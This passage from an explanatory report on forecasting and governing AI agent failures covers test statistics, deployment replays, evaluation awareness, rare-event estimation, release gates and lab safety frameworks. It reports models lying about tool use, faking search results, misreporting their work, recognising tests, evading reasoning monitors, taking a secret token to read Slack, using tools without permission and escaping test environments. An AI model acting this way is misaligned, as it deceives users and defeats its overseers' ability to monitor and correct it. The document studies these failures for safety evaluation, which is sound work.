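Meta says that the assistant itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". The bug may indeed have been outside the assistant, but that is a poor basis for deciding what to test, because the assistant and the recovery system behind it formed one product, and anyone could exploit the missing check through the assistant. The gym's booking software had a similar weakness.

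After finding the flaw, Meta disabled the tool and promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the company was also examining its other chatbots. Isaac and Tan found that Meta had agreed internally to leave its AI products on and pause one experiment.

A much simpler test would probably have found the problem. A tester could have created two Instagram accounts, asked the assistant to send a reset link for one to an unregistered address, and checked whether the link arrived. One attempt might have been enough, since a missing check tends to cause the same failure every time. The tester would have needed access to the real recovery system or an exact copy.

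## Estimating how often failures will occur after release

Most agent failures are intermittent, unlike Instagram's missing check, and the serious ones may be too rare to appear in a few hundred test runs. The company with the coding agent needs to know how often the agent will fail in 200,000 tasks a month, and may have to estimate this from tests with no failures.

### What a clean test proves

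Suppose the coding agent completes 3,000 test tasks without leaking a secret key. It may never leak one, or it may leak them rarely enough to have got through 3,000 tasks by luck. If the chance of a leak is p per task and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, to a close approximation:

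95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ number of clean runs

For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 1,000. At 200,000 tasks a month, the agent could still leak up to 200 keys a month. Lowering the bound to one expected leak a month would take about 600,000 clean runs, equal to three months of the agent's real workload. Even then, an agent exactly at the bound would have a 63% chance of at least one leak in any month.

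One leak in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 630, or about 316 leaks a month. The developer could fix the cause, but the tester couldn't treat the other 2,999 runs as evidence about the repaired agent, because the fix might not work or might cause a different failure. The tester would have to start the count again.

These bounds rely on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs were really 300 scenarios repeated ten times, and every repeat ended the same way, the bound would be 1 in 100.
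- The test tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work. Thousands of simple bug fixes reveal little about how it handles a database.
- The grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.
- The agent is the same in the test and in use, with the same model, harness and permissions, and it behaves the same way in both.

### Replaying past conversations

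The second assumption is false for most safety tests, including AISI's supply-chain scenarios, because their designers choose difficult prompts on purpose. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that starts from ordinary use instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
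2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then count how many replies the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Freezing the grader matters because otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in the rate came from the model or from the measurement.

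The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine include inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished work. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, coding-agent traffic and conversations with attached files, so these results mostly concern chatbot use.

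OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but some forecasts were off by much more. The table shows selected results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
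|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools and "calculator hacking" (using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web) both became about 3.2 times as common in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted one increase almost exactly but underestimated the other by a factor of 21. A developer relying on the inaccurate forecast would have thought that problem was nearly solved.

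### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had previously made models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the older test in seven (54%).

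The comparison covers only thirteen cases. Four came from GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the other nine comparisons retrospectively. Only the simulation was right in five cases, and three of those concerned extremist content, where the older test had scored every model at 0.0% and so couldn't predict any change. This is a weakness of the older test, but it accounts for much of the gap between the two methods.

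Before examining GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their method would be more accurate than a much simpler forecast, which assumed no change from GPT-5.2. The method did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the hypothesis. The scoring method gives most weight to large errors in common misbehaviours, so the simulation's success on lying about tools was roughly cancelled out by its error on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking made the total worse.

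OpenAI emphasises the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of 11. Developers most need to know about large changes, but this comparison favours the simulation because the no-change forecast is off by at least that factor in every one of those categories. Among the nine categories that changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only three. Nobody knows before release which categories will change a lot, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works well.

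Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The new forecasts were blind to the outcomes but weren't made entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes, one that had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was and one that had weakened the older test. The simulation's estimates still beat the older test's in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they say this result no longer counts as confirmatory.

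To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model. Any difference between the simulated and real failure rates had to come from the simulation, since neither the model nor the users had changed. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year.

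OpenAI has since changed how it reports its forecasts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If both simulations produce half the true failure rate, the predicted ratio between the models will still be right. The method can't remove an error that affects only one of the models.

### Finding misbehaviour nobody has listed

A forecast for 20 categories doesn't cover failures outside them, so the audit in step three matters as much as the forecasts. Williams and colleagues found retrospectively that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. This is only one example, though, and the behaviour was fairly common.

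After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The audit should have caught any new kind that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, assuming that it never misses a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample and that there are no more than ten new kinds to find. If the same threshold applied to the coding agent's tasks, a new kind of failure could occur five times a month without the audit finding it.

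Outsiders can't normally replay OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues regenerated replies to 100,000 of these and found an average error of 2.44 times, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations, given that the error for recent private data was 1.75 times. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents. WildChat conversations are mostly short and involve few tools, so an outside assessor of the coding agent would need a different source. The company adopting the agent can use its own records of past tasks, which are a better source.

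### Extending the replay to agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. If the new model opens a file that the old one never opened, the old records don't contain that file's contents. Letting the new model use the live systems would solve this, but it could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to estimate.

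Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 trajectories, records of an agent's actions and the responses to them, from OpenAI employees' work with its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original work, and they simulated how GPT-5.5 would have continued it. The tool simulator could consult:

- the original trajectory, so that the same command received the same answer
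- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only versions of network services.

A GPT-5.4-based judge measured realism by trying to pick the real continuation of a task when shown it alongside a simulated one. The judge picked the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

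A simulation can look realistic and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a small difference in when a tool fails could change the rate a great deal. The sample also included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code. A newer judge classified later simulations as real somewhat less often, 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

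Comparisons with real use provide stronger evidence than a judge's guesses, but for agents OpenAI has published few of them:

| Forecast | What OpenAI has compared with real use |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT | Actual rates, but retrospectively |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT | Actual rates in 20 categories, with blind forecasts |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | No fair comparison, because OpenAI had changed the simulation |
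| GPT-5.4 as a coding agent | A replay of the same model, which gave rates similar to the real ones |
| GPT-5.5 as a coding agent | No comparison in the June study |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent | Internal monitoring, which showed an increase "of similar magnitude" |
| GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent | No comparison in the system card, which came out on the day of release |

The replay of GPT-5.4 shows that the simulated tools were reasonably faithful, but it doesn't test a forecast about a new model. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to such a test. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI observed a similar increase when its staff used the model. But OpenAI gives no figures for the real increase, and some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of Sol that employees were already using. OpenAI's *How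 we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring now in place on the company's internal traffic. With that monitoring, OpenAI could publish a fuller comparison.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what an agent forecast looks like. The replay covered 54,218 tasks, and Astra received 34 serious flags while Sol received 73. All of these flags were at severity 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which is important for assessing the risk of unauthorised access.

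At Astra's rate, the coding agent's 200,000 tasks would produce about 125 such flags a month. Because the estimate comes from only 34 events, chance alone could put the number anywhere from roughly 90 to 175. The company's tasks would also differ from those of OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI treats the result as evidence mainly about internal use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* estimates the highest bar in the earlier Sol forecast at about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks. At that rate, the coding agent would produce about 500 failures a month, although OpenAI called the absolute rates low.

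### When the model recognises a test

A forecast also fails if the model behaves better in tests than in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Its effect on a measured failure rate could be small or enormous. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use:

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

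If an agent never fails in tests it recognises, recognising 5% of them lowers the measured failure rate to 95% of the true rate. Recognising 99% lowers it to 1% of the true rate, so an agent that fails 200 times a month would appear to fail twice a month.

To study this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from traditional tests, which contained obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%).

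A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about this while working, or change its behaviour because of it. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", which is any thought about how someone will grade or monitor it. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In traditional tests, it ranged from 0.84% for one set of questions to 76% for tests of reward hacking, in which a model can score well by cheating. It also appeared to influence the model's decisions more often in tests of alignment. Recognising the test could ruin the result of an honesty test, though it probably does little harm in a maths exam.

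The simulation was less convincing for agents. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. So awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement, although this check can't detect awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

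An overall rate of 9.6% could also understate the problem if awareness is more common in dangerous tasks than in ordinary ones. A model might make a thousand routine edits without suspecting a test, then suspect one when it finds an unguarded password. The formula above would then underestimate the error, because it assumes that awareness is equally common in both kinds of task.

Tests can also overestimate how often failures will occur, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may take less care, as Astra perhaps did in AISI's tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model could do. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

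### Failures too rare for a replay

Replay can't measure failures that don't appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect it to work for behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. At that rate, the coding agent would have one failure every four years, while a product that handles 100 million tasks a month would have ten a month.

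One alternative is to extrapolate from near failures, an approach that Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They give each test prompt a continuous risk score, such as the probability that the model's answer will be harmful, instead of recording only whether the model failed. They then use the highest scores in a small test to predict the highest score among a much larger number of prompts.

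For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1% chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will have a 10% chance. The tester may not have seen any harmful answers, but can predict that some user will eventually send a prompt that often produces one.

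The method's weakness is that it assumes the pattern will continue. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested it on toxic prompts from WildChat, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word as the score. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, whereas random errors would have made some forecasts too high. Consistent underestimates are more dangerous than random errors because they make every model look safer than it is.

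The same paper proposes training models so that their worst scores follow a more predictable pattern. It reports much better forecasts after this training, with little or no loss of safety or performance. The models had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models might respond differently. The idea is still attractive for agents because a developer might prefer a slightly higher but predictable failure rate to one that nobody can estimate.

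### Biased sampling with a correction

Researchers can also make failures more common in the test and then correct for it. This technique, importance sampling, gives each result a weight:

weight = probability under the real model ÷ probability under the biased model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that resembles the original but gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the unsafe version and weight the results to estimate the original's rate. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

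Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would give the answer about 50 times. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's actual rate.

The method is unreliable if the original can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose the original also gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million. The 500 samples will almost certainly not include it, so the estimate will be half the true rate. If it appears once, its weight will be 100 and the estimate will jump to about 20%, a thousand times too high. The paper's solution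 is to make the model less safe in stages, aiming to raise the probability of every kind of failure by a similar amount.

Another problem is that the unsafe version of an agent would take harmful actions while it ran. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even in an evaluation. After the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026, this danger is a strong reason to try the method only with simulated tools or in a very secure sandbox.

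*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer variant that samples only from the original model, not the unsafe one. The method regularly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure, using the model's internal representations to identify them. In simplified form, a tester might continue one of these answers ten times instead of once and count each result as a tenth. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling, but the method would help little with failures that give no early sign.

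Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that existing methods remain fragile for the rarest events. Some are systematically biased, and some return an estimate of zero. A zero is especially misleading because it looks reassuring but may only mean that the search failed. An assessor should therefore report how much searching was done, and could first try the method on a failure whose rate is already known from direct testing.

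### From misbehaviour to incidents

All of these methods forecast misbehaviour, and only a small part of misbehaviour leads to incidents. In the Astra replay, 13.6% of tasks received a flag at severity 1 or 2, for behaviour such as overstating confidence or success. That is more than 200 times as many as received a flag at severity 3. A rough estimate of incidents therefore needs two more factors:

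incidents a month = tasks a month × chance of serious misbehaviour × share the safeguards miss × share that causes harm or crosses a real boundary

The company would have about six incidents a month if the coding agent had Astra's rate of severity-3 flags, its permissions and monitors stopped 90% of the flagged actions, and half of the rest crossed a real boundary. The 90% and the half are invented, and published forecasts don't supply them. An error in either would affect the answer as much as an equal error in the replay. The company could estimate the 90% figure by running the flagged actions against its own permission checks in a sandbox.

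A forecast based on replaying past tasks will miss some incidents. Past tasks contain few hijacking attempts, and attackers will invent new ones for the new agent. A replay of customers' work wouldn't have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during an evaluation. Users may also give a more capable agent harder tasks and wider permissions than they gave the old one, so even a perfect replay wouldn't represent the new agent's work.

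Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. Suppose a replay predicts 125 serious actions a month, the developer retrains the agent before releasing it, and 20 a month occur after release. The lower number could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the retraining worked. To tell which, the developer can replay the same tasks with the retrained agent before release and record a second forecast. If that forecast is also about 20, the retraining probably caused the reduction.

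## Deciding whether and how to release the agent

Once a company has estimated how often an agent will fail, it has to decide whether to release the agent. Suppose the software company expects six incidents a month from its coding agent, most of them leaked keys. It could release the agent anyway, if the work is worth that many incidents. It could fix the cause and test again, or restrict the agent, for instance by blocking it from opening public pull requests. It could also stage the release, giving the agent to one team first and to the others only if that goes well, or withhold the agent altogether.

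These decisions need different amounts of evidence. A fix calls for a fresh round of tests, while a restriction usually needs fewer.

### What a deployment gate needs

A deployment gate is a point at which an agent must meet stated conditions before it goes into wider use. Someone has to set the threshold before the results arrive, because people who have spent months building an agent can usually find a reason to accept six incidents a month, but this is harder if they have already agreed on a maximum of two.

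The release criteria also need to specify the required evidence, so that nobody can replace a failed test with an easier one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how OpenAI verified them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews both reports and advises management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

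Someone must have the authority to refuse to release the agent. At OpenAI, management makes the final decision after hearing the group's advice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The software company might instead give its head of security a veto, because the manager who asked for the coding agent has a reason to approve it.

Finally, the release gate needs a rule for when to revisit a decision. The Decoder reports that OpenAI can re-evaluate an assessment when new data appears. A stronger rule would require the company to do so after specified events, such as a severe incident, a model update or a new permission.

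### How often a gate passes a bad agent

Even a gate with all of these features will sometimes pass an agent it should have stopped. Suppose the rule for the coding agent is "no failure in 3,000 runs", and the agent really fails once in 2,000 tasks. Its chance of passing is (1 − 1/2,000)^3,000, or about 22%. If released, it would fail about 100 times a month.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Failures a month after release |
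|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 200 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 2 |

The gate becomes much weaker if the developer can retest an unchanged agent until it passes. With three tries, the agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks has a 53% chance of passing at least once. A trivial edit to the prompt between tries wouldn't change this, so whoever makes the decision needs to see the failed tests as well as the final one.

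Requiring 10,000 clean runs would reduce that agent's chance of passing on a single try to 0.7%. But the same rule would have a 63% chance of rejecting an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks, which the company might have been happy to release. The right number of runs depends on how much harm a failure would do compared with the value of the work the company would lose by rejecting the agent.

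Staged release limits the harm from a wrong decision. If the coding agent fails once in 2,000 tasks, giving it only 10,000 tasks in its first month, 5% of the total, will lead to about five failures instead of 100. The chance of at least one failure is over 99%, so the company would probably learn of the problem before expanding the release. But if it notices only half of all failures, it has an 8% chance of noticing none. Early results are also a reliable guide only if the first team's work resembles everyone else's, and staged release is a poor way to discover a failure that would be disastrous even once.

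### How the companies' frameworks compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks for these decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that earlier versions of all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to making release depend on the risk assessment. It tracks capabilities related to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High level of capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

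This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its main weakness is the vague word "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, which gives others little basis for holding the company accountable.

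Anthropic has moved from a commitment to pause towards regular reporting. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of its deployed models. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still choose to pause when the policy doesn't require it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has separate sections on the reports' contents, publication and external review.

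Anthropic's experience shows why fixed thresholds are hard to use. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. How strict the plan is therefore depends on what these bodies will accept.

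All three companies rely heavily on their own people to decide. At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, made the company's rules for internal use much clearer. It separates research in sandboxes, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to everyone else. A model needs a safety review before it advances to each new stage. Internal deployment is a large step because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Before that step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly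 by replaying past coding work. In its September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind also extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The frameworks deal less clearly with unauthorised actions by a model than with misuse by people. OpenAI's thresholds measure a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. In 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI placed autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and bypassing safety mechanisms in "research categories", for which it was still developing tests. According to the AI Lab Watch essay, a High rating in biology requires only security controls and safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in cybersecurity probably also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use. Anthropic addresses its models' own conduct in sabotage risk reports,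 which it has committed to writing for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI has paused the use of models as well as deciding whether to release them. On 20 July, it disclosed that it had paused and then restored internal access to a model built for long tasks. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided separately when each type of work could resume.

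In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the breach and to early evidence that the company's Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company.

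Under a rule in the August announcement, if monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in June the on-call staff had let a suspicious evaluation run.

A real case followed within five weeks, on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but that the run stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert fell under the August rule, staff took far longer than the rule allowed. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent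 layers of network blocking. It now stops such runs automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, without waiting for a person to decide.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra that month with stronger safeguards and limited its advanced cyber features to vetted users.

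OpenAI has continued to give customers access to these features in stages. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers in its most restricted access tier. It planned to add the tier's other approved customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

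Those figures are a good reason to let defenders use the model and to keep it away from attackers, but they don't measure how many attacks the restrictions have prevented. Vetting users also addresses only misuse. Nobody had asked Astra to attack outsiders when it did so in AISI's simulations, so checking its users' identities wouldn't have helped.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had planned an October launch and expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In tests, the model tried to use tools or services without proper permission and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,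 said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference.

The decision is probably the best public example of a developer acting on a propensity finding. The faults Jain described were in the model's conduct, not in the capabilities that the Preparedness Framework's thresholds measure. But she gave no figure for the standard the model missed, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard again.

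OpenAI kept the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for possible further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the new model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 may still have been a great improvement on GPT-6.1. But honest reporting was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 was worse in this respect than GPT-6, which customers already had.

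### Safety cases

A safety case could make release decisions easier to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

For example, the software company might claim that its coding agent will cause no more than one severe incident a month. It could argue that the agent attempts 100 seriously harmful actions a month, that permissions block 90% of them, and that monitors stop 90% of the remaining ten. A reviewer can challenge each number and the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. If monitors miss the same kinds of actions that permissions miss, there could be as many as ten incidents a month, and a single overall safety score would not show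 this weakness.

OpenAI set out guidelines for a version of this on 29 September. They cover three lines of defence, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding a model for cheating.
- Containment should stop the model from escaping, and developers should use versions of the model itself to attack the sandbox and find gaps.
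- Monitoring should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting limits past which training must stop. But they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, so a convincing safety case for a training run wouldn't show that the finished agent is safe to give access to a customer's email account.

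OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but concedes one of the main objections to them, that engineers can argue rigorously that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe, while AI models may develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability. Its *How we measure alignment*, published in December, adds that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A developer that updates its models every few weeks could therefore struggle to keep a safety case current.

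Another objection is that the tests behind the argument may mislead. OpenAI's December post partly answers this. In a study it describes, models that often thought about how someone would grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This suggests the tests can help a developer choose between two models, even if they can't establish the true failure rate. A release gate that requires a model to be better than the last one therefore has firmer evidence behind it than one that requires the model to cause fewer than, say, two incidents a month.

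A safety case can also be one-sided, since its author usually wants to release the product. The best reply is that developers would rely on the same reasoning even if they didn't write it down, and a written case gives critics specific claims to challenge, though only if the developer lets them see it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

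### What the law requires

The law mostly requires developers to assess risks and disclose what they do about them. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models (including with adversarial tests), reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither the EU nor California requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

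GovAI notes that these laws build on the companies' own frameworks. Some voluntary commitments have therefore become legal requirements, but developers still write the frameworks and can revise them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European requirements. It covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight.

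Much of what developers do to assess risk before release is voluntary. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company that adopts an agent therefore can't assume that a regulator has judged the agent safe just because its release was legal.

### Who judges the developers

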